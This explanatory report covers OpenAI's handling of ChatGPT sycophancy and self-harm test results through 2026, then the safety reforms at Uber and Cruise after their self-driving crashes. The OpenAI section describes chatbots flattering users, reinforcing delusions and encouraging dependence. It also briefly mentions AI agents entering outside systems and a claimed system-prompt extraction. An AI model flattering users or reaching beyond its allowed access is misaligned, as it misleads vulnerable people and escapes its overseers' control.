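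Between May and August 2026, two smaller updates to GPT-5.5 Instant brought its score back to 98.9%, but the score fell again when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it. OpenAI reported that the earlier fall, for GPT-5.5 Instant, was not statistically significant and that GPT-5.6 Sol was largely comparable to its predecessor. The evidence is tentative, but it is what we would expect if each new model loses a little of the correction made to the last.

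Self-harm is a clearer case. In the simulated conversations, the share of replies that broke policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but launched the model anyway, saying it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model on real users. It gave a similar explanation in March, when GPT-5.3 Instant also did worse on self-harm.

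The 2026 launch looks uncomfortably like the one in April 2025, when a good result from real users also outweighed a warning. After the 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches based on proxy measures "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". However, the 2026 trials gave OpenAI a much better reason to launch, because they tested for harmful replies, while the 2025 A/B test had mainly shown that people liked the model.

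A trial of this size is still a weak test when the harm is rare. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.1 system card that such trials have wide error bars for sensitive conversations. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations with the old model goes badly, and each model has 100,000 conversations. The old model would produce about 10 bad conversations. A new model that was 50% worse would produce about 15, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

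A regression on one test doesn't have to block a launch. OpenAI makes these tests deliberately difficult, and GPT-5.6 Sol also made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on a set of hard prompts, so a reasonable person could decide that the new model was better overall. But the system cards don't give a score that would have blocked the launch, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI made a considered exception or would never block a launch over these tests. OpenAI did pause training in 2026, but it did so because agents had entered outside systems.

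The pledge to value hands-on testing is even harder to check. The launch cards for ChatGPT's everyday models don't report whether expert testers had doubts or how OpenAI handled them, so OpenAI could keep or break the pledge without leaving public evidence.

### Small updates and early testers

OpenAI now announces changes that it might once have made quietly. According to TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business*, OpenAI told users in mid-March 2026 that it had reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3, such as hints that the chatbot had something surprising to reveal. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May that GPT-5.5 Instant would give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers. The April 2025 update was about the same size as these changes, but OpenAI didn't proactively announce it. OpenAI was still publishing its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) at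 the end of October, almost 18 months after the pledge.

OpenAI gives known limitations less prominence. On 29 October 2026, it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. The new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI disclosed this in an addendum to the model's system card, but Infobae found that the addendum gave the error rates only in a chart, not in the text. Few users of the free version will have read the addendum.

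Outsiders also cannot confirm that OpenAI announces every change, because they have no list of model versions to compare with the release notes. OpenAI's system cards warn that older models' scores come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores at launch, so the models do keep changing after release.

The early testing of GPT-5.5 is the closest match to the alpha phase OpenAI promised. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners before the April release. But OpenAI had said interested users could opt into the alpha phase. Partners trying out a model for coding and research are unlikely to notice if it flatters lonely users. OpenAI promised the phase only "in some cases", so the pledge would be difficult to break.

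### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Some users were upset because, according to Surge AI, they found GPT-4o more personable and engaging, and GPT-5 stiff and robotic. Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. This was not the version it had withdrawn in April, but its sycophancy score was still almost three times GPT-5's. Restoring it was kind to people who had become attached to it, but it also undid the reduction in sycophancy for anyone who chose it.

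Later that year, pressure to please users also came from inside the company. A New York Times investigation in November 2025 reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told staff in October that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and had set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. The model did slightly worse on emotional reliance than its predecessor. The timing suggests that this decline was linked to the push for more users but doesn't prove it, since a friendlier style needn't make people dependent.

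Lawsuits pushed OpenAI the other way. The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. The *Journal* linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Some of these cases involved other AI models, and such a link doesn't show that the chatbot caused the death.

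OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Like the withdrawal of Tay, this change takes no continuing effort to maintain, and it is the most reliable one in the episode. The lawsuits may have hastened the retirement, but OpenAI regularly retires old models, so it might have happened anyway.

Legal risk may also help explain why OpenAI's published tests moved from flattery to self-harm and emotional reliance, which are closer to what families sue over. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its aims. On 14 October 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI over flattery itself. She accused it of concealing features that make ChatGPT extraordinarily obliging in order to keep people, including minors, on the platform. If companies measure what they might have to defend in court, OpenAI could start publishing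 a sycophancy score again.

### What outside tests found

Independent research broadly supports OpenAI's claim that its newer models are safer for vulnerable users. Digital Trends reports that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These results are stronger evidence than OpenAI's own because the researchers had no product to launch.

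OpenAI's figures need careful reading, even where outsiders agree with the trend they show. The company said in October 2026 that its newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. But in its August card, OpenAI reported only 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test that fits the same description. The 99% may come from a later model that follows the policies more often, or from a revised test, in which case users may not be getting better replies.

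Excessive agreement in everyday conversations has been harder to reduce. In the *Science* study, 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, took the user's side in personal dilemmas 49% more often than people did. This is an average across companies, so it can't show whether ChatGPT improved after the rollback, but it suggests that a model can become safer in a crisis and still be too agreeable about a quarrel with a friend. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist who tried to provoke flattery in five ways disagreed with users who thought ChatGPT was as bad as ever, though five informal attempts aren't enough to settle whether it had improved.

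Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman in 2025 that fully dealing with sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers build and train models. The update of 29 October 2026 fits his prediction. Eighteen months after the rollback, OpenAI was again reducing what it called excessively flattering language in its release notes, such as the compliments that often came before the useful part of an answer. Some of the old behaviour had survived or returned, though it was much milder than in April 2025 and OpenAI did not have to withdraw the model.

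OpenAI also changed its written rules that month. According to Tom's Guide, a new version of the Model Spec dropped most of its detailed instructions on style and called for the tone to adapt to each person's preferences. A model can adapt its tone to someone without agreeing with them, and honesty is one of the five values in the new text. But the prompt that Pliny claimed to have extracted in 2025 also included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone, so a published measure of flattery would be especially useful now.

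OpenAI did not publish a measure of how much the October update reduced flattery. According to Infobae, the AI news site Mixed observed that the release note contained no example conversations and no comparative results on flattery. The addendum does give results for health. In OpenAI's general health test, answers became about 12% shorter and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The score on its mental health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7.

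## Did safety management take hold in self-driving firms after the 2018 Uber death?

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The unit that ran the car, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, had no safety division at the time but had one nine months later. By June 2021, federal investigators had concluded that the unit had done more than they asked, though by then Uber had sold the unit. The evidence that other self-driving companies made similar changes is weaker.

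Outsiders know much more about this case than about the chatbot failures, because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data and the company's records and interviewed its staff. Most of what follows comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### What the software did in the last six seconds

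The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Its sensors detected Herzberg in time to stop, but the software predicted an object's path from its category, and it kept changing the category it assigned to her.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
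| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" (an unknown object) |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle, then predicted that she would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Labelled her "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle, fully in the car's path, when it was too late to steer around her |
| 0.2 | Planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert |

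The car hit her at 39 mph.

Each time the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions. A single position can't show that someone is crossing the road, so the software repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane. It also didn't include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, although Uber trained its operators to expect it.

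The one-second gap at the end was deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they made it wait a second after detecting an emergency. At that speed, the car covered about 60 feet while it waited. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely, not if it would just make the collision less severe.

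The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but a British research centre got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy.

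### One operator and a phone

Because the Volvo's automatic braking was off and Uber's own was restricted, the operator was the main safeguard in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to BTW Media.

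The NTSB also blamed Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of protection against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The operator in the fatal crash had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. A new tablet made the recording easier, but the operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use it.

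Uber had reason to know that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone ban, even though supervisors rarely checked the video from inside the cars. It fired nine and retrained the other nine. During the same months, it stopped sending a second operator in the car, who was the person best placed to notice phone use.

Nobody at the unit worked full-time on connecting those facts. The unit had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also managed safety.

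### The four parts of a safety management system

A safety management system is an organisation-wide routine for finding hazards, controlling them, checking the controls and assigning responsibility. Airlines use such systems, and the version that US aviation regulators promote has four parts. An inattentive operator is a hazard that all four should address:

- Safety policy sets the rules and decides who is responsible. A senior person would be responsible for the risk that operators stop watching the road, and would have the authority to halt testing.
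- Risk management identifies hazards and chooses controls for them. Before removing the second operator, the company would have to work out what that person had been preventing and what would replace them.
- Safety assurance checks whether the controls work. Supervisors would regularly sample the video and track how often operators looked away.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication. Operators would learn why attention fades and how to report that they are struggling.

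Uber had pieces of this before the crash, and it filled in much of the rest afterwards.

| Part | Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Phone ban inside a larger booklet | Separate phone policy, which each operator signs |
| Risk management | One operator per car | Two operators, with at most four hours a shift in the driver's seat |
| Assurance | Cameras, but rare reviews of the video | Cameras that sound a chime and alert a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds |
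| Promotion | Training in driving and hazards | More training on distraction and fatigue, and a way for any employee to request a halt to testing |

The parts of safety management are much weaker alone. Uber's phone ban had little effect without regular checks. Checks alone would have caught more operators using their phones, but they wouldn't have led anyone to ask whether one person can stay alert for hours while a machine drives.

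### What Uber changed before it resumed testing

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test a week later, and in May 2018 the company closed its Tempe operation. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018 in Pittsburgh, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

Within nine months of the crash, Uber had completed an internal review and commissioned an outside one. Its engineers had changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. They had removed the one-second delay before braking and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash. They had also worked with Volvo to resolve the technical conflict that had been Uber's reason for switching off Volvo's emergency braking. They changed the frequency of Uber's radars and decided which system's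 commands took priority, so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its new software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber fixed that fault, but weaker evidence about similar faults, because the engineers already knew exactly what the software had to detect.

After the 2018 death, Uber created a safety department under an experienced manager and made its operational safety and training teams independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. It also formed an independent safety review board, according to The Nation Thailand.

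Uber made these changes under heavy pressure, but some went further than anyone required. Pennsylvania's guidance allowed a single operator at speeds up to 25 mph, and Uber used two. Uber also reorganised before the NTSB made any formal recommendations. Haunschild and Rhee's research on car recalls suggests that voluntary changes like these involve deeper learning than mandated ones.

### How the NTSB judged the changes

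In November 2019, the NTSB concluded that Uber's plans and its new oversight of operators had begun to address the deficiencies behind the crash. It thought the organisational changes might bring the most long-term benefit, and it recommended that Uber complete its safety management system. Uber expected to need until 2024 to do so.

The NTSB later closed the recommendation with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action". Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told Aurora, which had bought the unit, that only five other highway safety recommendations had earned this rating since 2010 (Aurora, 2021). He credited the unit with setting up the system, working openly with regulators and promoting the idea to the rest of the industry.

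This is the strongest endorsement of any change covered so far, but the timing is odd. Aurora published the interview in June 2021, while the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the closing date as 26 April 2024. The NTSB had evidently made its decision by the time of the interview, about three years before Uber had expected to finish, so either the work went unusually fast or the NTSB was satisfied with an incomplete system. The endorsement was also partly for promoting safety management to others, which shows commitment but not that the unit's own controls worked.

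Uber's driving after the restart also provided little test of its safety system. When the NTSB adopted its report, 11 months after the restart, Uber was still driving only on the same one-mile loop. American drivers cause roughly one death for every 100 million miles, so a small, slow fleet could go many years without killing anyone, even if its safety system achieved nothing. Data on how often the cameras recorded operators looking away would be much more informative.

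### What survived the sale to Aurora

In August 2020, Uber pledged to publish more safety information about its self-driving cars, Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. Less than four months later, in December, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora and stopped developing its own self-driving cars, so there was little time to see whether the pledge would work.

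Some of the people who had led the reforms moved with the unit to Aurora, including Nat Beuse, the unit's head of safety, who became Aurora's chief safety officer in 2023. If firms lose lessons when people leave, as the research on forgetting suggests, keeping these people with the unit was a good way to preserve what they had learned.

In its slides, Aurora (2024) also still lists a safety management system among the kinds of evidence that its vehicles are safe. But a company can keep such a system and change the practices within it. The NTSB's closure of its recommendation does not show whether Aurora kept the four-hour limit or the second operator, and BTW Media points out that the closure can't prove how Uber's original organisation would perform today.

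Uber's own record is harder to classify because it stopped developing self-driving cars two years after the restart. Its reforms lasted until then and continued in some form under another owner.

### How a safety case differs

A safety management system is a continuing routine that covers a whole organisation. A safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence such as test results.

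Uber never had to write out its argument for the Tempe tests, but part of it appears to have been that the software could acceptably miss a hazard because the operator would notice and take over in time. A safety case would have required evidence that operators would do this. With one operator per car, few checks of the video and 18 known phone violations, Uber would have struggled to provide any.

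The main claim in Aurora's safety case is that its self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". The full case contains 460 claims, including supporting claims about foreseeable misuse and the company's trustworthiness. The safety management system produces evidence for some of these claims, and the safety case shows where evidence is missing.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover, including risk analysis and the testing of the automated driving itself. While the standard was still a draft, the NTSB noted that it focused on finished vehicles that need no human driver and was not expected to give comprehensive guidance for testing. So it didn't directly address the kind of testing in which Herzberg was killed, where a company relied on a person to catch an unfinished system's mistakes.

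### Did other companies follow?

At the hearing on the crash, Transport Topics reported, Sumwalt asked the rest of the industry, "Uber is now working on a safety management system. Are you?" He added that companies did not need to have a crash first. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), he also told senators that the safety culture of the many other developers still concerned him.

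The NTSB's six recommendations had mixed results.

| Recipient | What the NTSB asked for | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | Finish the safety management system | Closed |
| The association of state motor vehicle officials | Tell states about the crash and urge them to review companies' test plans | Closed in December 2020 |
| The federal road safety agency (two recommendations) | Require safety reports from companies that test on public roads, and evaluate them | Open |
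| Arizona (two recommendations) | Require applications to test, and have experts review them | Not listed as closed |

The four remaining recommendations would have required safety planning or had officials check it. The association could complete its task by informing the states, whether or not they acted. Arizona has since passed a law on notification and certification, but BTW Media reports that it still relies substantially on statements from operators and companies.

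The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) refused to make reports compulsory in March 2020. In its reply to the NTSB, NHTSA (2020) argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary publication was the quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. There was no accepted score for how well a car recognises pedestrians, but officials could still have asked how many people were in the car and who checked that they were watching the road. The answers would have exposed the main weaknesses in Uber's testing.

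By late 2019, only 16 companies had submitted voluntary safety reports to the agency, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator. The NTSB found that many of the reports lacked meaningful safety or technical information. Aurora continued the practice with its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022), which describes how its vehicles should respond when something goes wrong, but no official had to decide whether the description was adequate.

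Industry guidance expanded. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of carmakers and self-driving developers, issued guidance in 2021 on adapting safety management systems to vehicle testing. Testifying to Congress for Aurora, Beuse said that in 2017 the US transport department listed three standards for developers to consider, and in 2021 it listed 20. Companies therefore had more advice available, but these figures don't measure how many followed it. Waymo, a robotaxi company with the same parent as Google, published an account of its approach to safety cases in 2023. Outsiders can judge the method from such an account, but they would need the underlying evidence to tell whether the conclusions Waymo reaches with it are sound.

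The clearest sign that the lesson spread comes from Pennsylvania. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced their 2018 testing guidance. By late 2019, all six developers testing there had applied for permits, though the process was voluntary, and all had two people in each car. The state had sent every application back for more information before approving it, which was a modest form of outside review.

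### Can a safety system exist only on paper?

The main criticism of safety management systems is that a company can have the documents and meetings without letting them affect its decisions. Uber's record before the crash supports this. Its written policy was to test operators for drugs before hiring them, at random and after crashes, but the Tempe operator never took a test, even though her supervisor reached the scene soon after the crash and could have asked for one. The NTSB found no sign that drugs had affected her driving, but it treated the failure to test her as evidence of a poor safety culture.

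The NTSB found that Uber's drug policy had existed mostly on paper before the crash. The policy's main requirements stayed the same afterward, but the practice changed. Uber's records showed regular drug tests, both before hiring and at random, and the NTSB accepted the records as evidence of full compliance.

It is easy to inspect a drug-testing log but harder to tell whether the head of safety could delay a vehicle test that managers wanted. Uber told the NTSB that any employee could ask for testing to stop, but the useful evidence would be how often employees asked and what happened when they did. Cruise also had a safety management system before its October 2023 crash, so having one is poor evidence that a company will respond well when something goes wrong.

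California requires companies to report how often a test car's self-driving system disengages, but this figure can be a misleading measure of safety. The NTSB relayed the criticism that a company could lower its figure by letting the system keep driving in riskier situations, while a cautious company that demanded more safeguards would look worse.

The best evidence about Uber came from investigators who could examine records the company would not normally publish. They may soon provide similar evidence about Waymo. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists two Waymo cases from January 2026 that were still open in April. In one, a car in Austin passed a school bus that was loading children. In the other, a car in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the road midblock, as Herzberg had been.

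## What became of Cruise's overhaul after the October 2023 crash?

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. Cruise, which was about 80% owned by General Motors (GM), halted its fleet, replaced most of its leaders and gave a new safety chief the power to block any return to the road. It also had to work out why its existing safety management system hadn't been enough, whereas Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division when its car killed Elaine Herzberg. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business 14 months after the crash, before Cruise's changes had faced a serious test.

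### How the car came to drag her

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, originated the UL 4600 safety standard.

The empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The woman got clear of the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's.

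1. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and its driver later fled. The Cruise software had been tracking both of them on paths that crossed, but it did not consider that they might collide.
2. The software lost track of her within a second, and after that recognised her only intermittently.
3. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. Immediate braking would have avoided her, but the car sent the command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.
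4. The car ran over her and stopped. One-twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over.
5. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and came to rest with a rear tyre on her legs.

The car set off again because its software had classified a frontal collision as a side collision, and Cruise had programmed it to pull over after side collisions. The car's own body blocked much of its laser sensors' view of the pedestrian just before the impact, which contributed to the mistake. Because of a map error, the car also didn't register that it was already in the outermost lane. One of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise them. The car stopped when it detected a slipping wheel, though it didn't identify her body as the cause. It might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

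*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have chosen to have its cars pull over after a collision because San Francisco officials had complained for months about stalled robotaxis blocking traffic and fire crews. If so, a fix for one public failure helped cause a worse one. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Requiring the car to wait for them after any collision would have blocked traffic for a few seconds.

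Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". It was unusual, but Koopman argues that people do get knocked into the next lane, and that a car can slow down when a collision beside it looks likely without predicting where someone will land.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer posted on the company's internal chat that the car had moved forward with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise met officials later that day. Cruise planned to show the officials a 45-second video of the whole crash, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions.

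In three of the four meetings, including those with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. In the fourth meeting, city transport, police and fire officials saw the dragging clearly and asked about it.

These findings come from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired the day after the DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. In its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the firm blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

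The inquiry also found that Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. It attributed the omission to a paralegal working with little oversight, but Koopman points to messages in the inquiry's report in which a deputy general counsel and the communications director approved a draft that didn't mention the dragging.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting, which would be odd if Cruise wanted to conceal it. However, in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge concerned the written report rather than the failed video calls, so the two accounts don't contradict each other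 on every point, but the firm's conclusion now looks generous to Cruise.

Cruise treated journalists worse. Well into the afternoon of 3 October, it was still showing them a video that ended before the dragging, although staff had received the full version at 6:28 that morning. Its communications chief wrote that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

### Where was General Motors?

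Quinn Emanuel represented Cruise and GM jointly. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, objects that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's and almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. According to the report, Cruise largely operated independently. The report also states that Cruise disclosed the dragging in its third report to NHTSA "at the urging of GM", but gives no names or further details.

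That one detail is to GM's credit, but readers can't tell when GM learned of the dragging or why the first two reports omitted it. There is more reason to ask because GM executives held four of the seven seats on Cruise's board, GM's head of product safety met regularly with Cruise's leaders before the crash, and Cruise reported major incidents to GM (Mathews, 2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*). Smith's objection is strong, especially since GM went on to direct the reforms.

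The inquiry lost some of its witnesses because of the overhaul. About a week after the crash, two remote operators told a Cruise employee what they had seen, including that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of them only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other never replied, so Quinn Emanuel had to rely on the employee's notes. Research on forgetting describes how companies lose old lessons when staff leave, but here departing staff took evidence with them while Cruise was still working out what to learn from the crash.

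### The safety system that nobody examined

GM said in its annual report for 2022 that safety would be the "gating metric" for Cruise's expansion, supported by the company's safety management system. Cruise also described a release process with several stages of testing before formal approval for driverless service.

Neither the law firm nor Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical causes, examined how well that system worked. As Koopman notes, this means it isn't known whether Cruise had identified the danger of moving again after a collision and accepted it, or had missed it. The remedy would be to change who can accept a risk if Cruise had accepted the danger, or to find hazards in a better way if it had missed it.

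One former employee told Mathews that when the service began in 2022, even small problems led Cruise to reduce its fleet or stop it entirely. Another said that by 2023 the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was basically making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". After the October crash, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the cars, and Vogt and his chief operating officer replied that the data didn't justify it. If these accounts are right, Cruise used to stop when something went wrong but lost that habit as it grew. That would be much like the drift from safety back to innovation that Haunschild and colleagues found in drug companies.

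Quinn Emanuel's recommendations dealt mainly with communication:

- A small team of lawyers, engineers and government specialists should handle regulators and report to the chief executive.
- A crisis team should stay in place until the crisis is over. Cruise had disbanded its team within 24 hours.
- Cruise should revise its incident procedure and actually follow it, since staff had abandoned the old one as "too manually intensive".
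- A safety chief or senior engineer, together with a regulatory lawyer, should approve every accident report.

Cruise promised to act on all the recommendations. They were sensible, but they would mostly have improved what happened after the woman was injured, and even there they didn't cover the failure to call an ambulance. A bystander contacted the emergency services, and there is no sign that anyone working for Cruise did.

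### What Cruise changed, and when

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise pauses driverless cars in every city |
| 2 November 2023 | It files a recall of 950 cars to update their software |
| Mid-November 2023 | It pauses supervised and manual driving too |
| November 2023 | Co-founders Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan resign |
| December 2023 | It dismisses nine more leaders and lays off 24% of staff, about 900 people |
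| February 2024 | It appoints Steve Kenner as chief safety officer |
| May 2024 | It announces a return to testing in Phoenix, with human drivers ready to take over |

Cruise called the pauses and the recall voluntary, but it had more choice in some of these decisions than in others. It paused its driverless cars two days after California suspended its permits, and filed the recall while NHTSA was already investigating. The pause in mid-November is better evidence that Cruise acted willingly, because California still allowed it to test with a person behind the wheel. Cruise stopped the roughly 70 vehicles it was still driving that way or manually (Cruise, 2023).

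The recall fixed the most obvious fault. Cruise reported that with the new software the car would have stayed where it was after hitting the pedestrian. But the defect described in the recall was only the decision to pull over, not speeding up towards someone in a crosswalk or losing track of a person whom another car had just hit. Cruise said it had updated its software to deal with "the underlying issues", which might have covered those faults, but outsiders couldn't check.

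Cruise also lost 11 executives, including its founders, chief operating officer and chief legal officer, according to WardsAuto. The people responsible for the worst decisions were gone, which sent the staff a very clear signal. But most of the 900 layoffs were probably made to save money. GM was cutting about $1 billion from Cruise's spending for 2024 (Shepardson, 2024), and Cruise had less work for its staff while all its cars were parked.

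### A safety chief with a veto

In November 2023, Cruise said its new chief safety officer would report directly to the chief executive. When it hired Kenner for the job three months later, Vogt, the chief executive, had left and two co-presidents were running the company. Kenner reported to one of them, Craig Glidden, who was also GM's head of legal and policy. Cruise said Kenner would also work directly with the board.

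Kenner's authority mattered more than whom he reported to. By May 2024, according to Mathews, he could veto every step of the return to the road, even putting manually driven cars on the street. This was a full launch gate, and a clearer one than anything Google or OpenAI described after their failures. It also addressed the complaint that Vogt had decided on deployments alone.

Kenner had worked at Uber, Aurora, Ford, Apple and the self-driving truck company Kodiak. Safety specialists who change companies can bring lessons from an accident to firms that didn't have it, but his career doesn't show which of Cruise's new practices, if any, came from Uber's experience.

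In 2024 he also announced that Cruise would hold its cars to the standard of a "role model driver" instead of a "better-than-average driver", according to EV A2Z's *Cruise targets role model driver status for self driving tech*, which relays a report in Automotive News. The difference matters here because a fleet can have fewer crashes per mile than human drivers while one of its cars does something that no attentive person would do. Exponent conceded that an attentive driver would not have carried on without checking what the car had hit. Under the new standard, Cruise could not defend that behaviour by citing a good average, but it could use the standard to block a launch only if someone turned it into tests with pass marks.

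### Penalties and orders

| Authority | What it imposed |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits, October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million, a plan to correct its crash reporting, and regular reports and quarterly meetings for at least two years |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000, a safety compliance programme and annual reports under a three-year agreement |

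Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports the first fine. Cruise had initially offered $75,000. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* gives the prosecutors' terms. Prosecutors could revive the criminal charge if Cruise broke the agreement.

The three fines total about $2.1 million, equal to about seven hours of Cruise's losses in 2023, when it lost $2.7 billion. Its settlement with the injured woman, which Mathews puts at between $8 million and $12 million, was several times larger. The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines or the settlement, because it halted the company's driverless service in its home city and its plans to expand.

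The federal orders were also useful because they required Cruise to tell NHTSA how many miles it drove, how many cars it used, whether they operated without a driver, which traffic laws they broke and how it measured their safety. NHTSA had refused to demand safety reports from the whole industry after the 2018 Uber crash. It now required similar reports from Cruise, after Cruise had withheld information.

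### What passed to General Motors

In December 2024, GM announced that it would leave the robotaxi business and stop funding Cruise, which was still losing money. In January 2025, NHTSA closed its investigation of Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians, noting that the company had ceased operations and that no version of its driving system was on public roads, according to ABC News' *NHTSA closes preliminary investigation into General Motors' Cruise robotaxis*.

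Carscoops describes Cruise as folded into GM's autonomous driving department. That suggests some continuity, but it doesn't show which of Cruise's engineers, software or safety practices were still part of GM's driver-assistance and self-driving work by 2026.

Some of the people who knew the reforms best were senior GM staff, so GM had first-hand experience of the overhaul whatever happened to Cruise's own employees. Glidden kept his job at GM while he helped run Cruise. Regina Carto, GM's head of product safety, was talking to Kenner almost daily in spring 2024 and had joined all his meetings with NHTSA.

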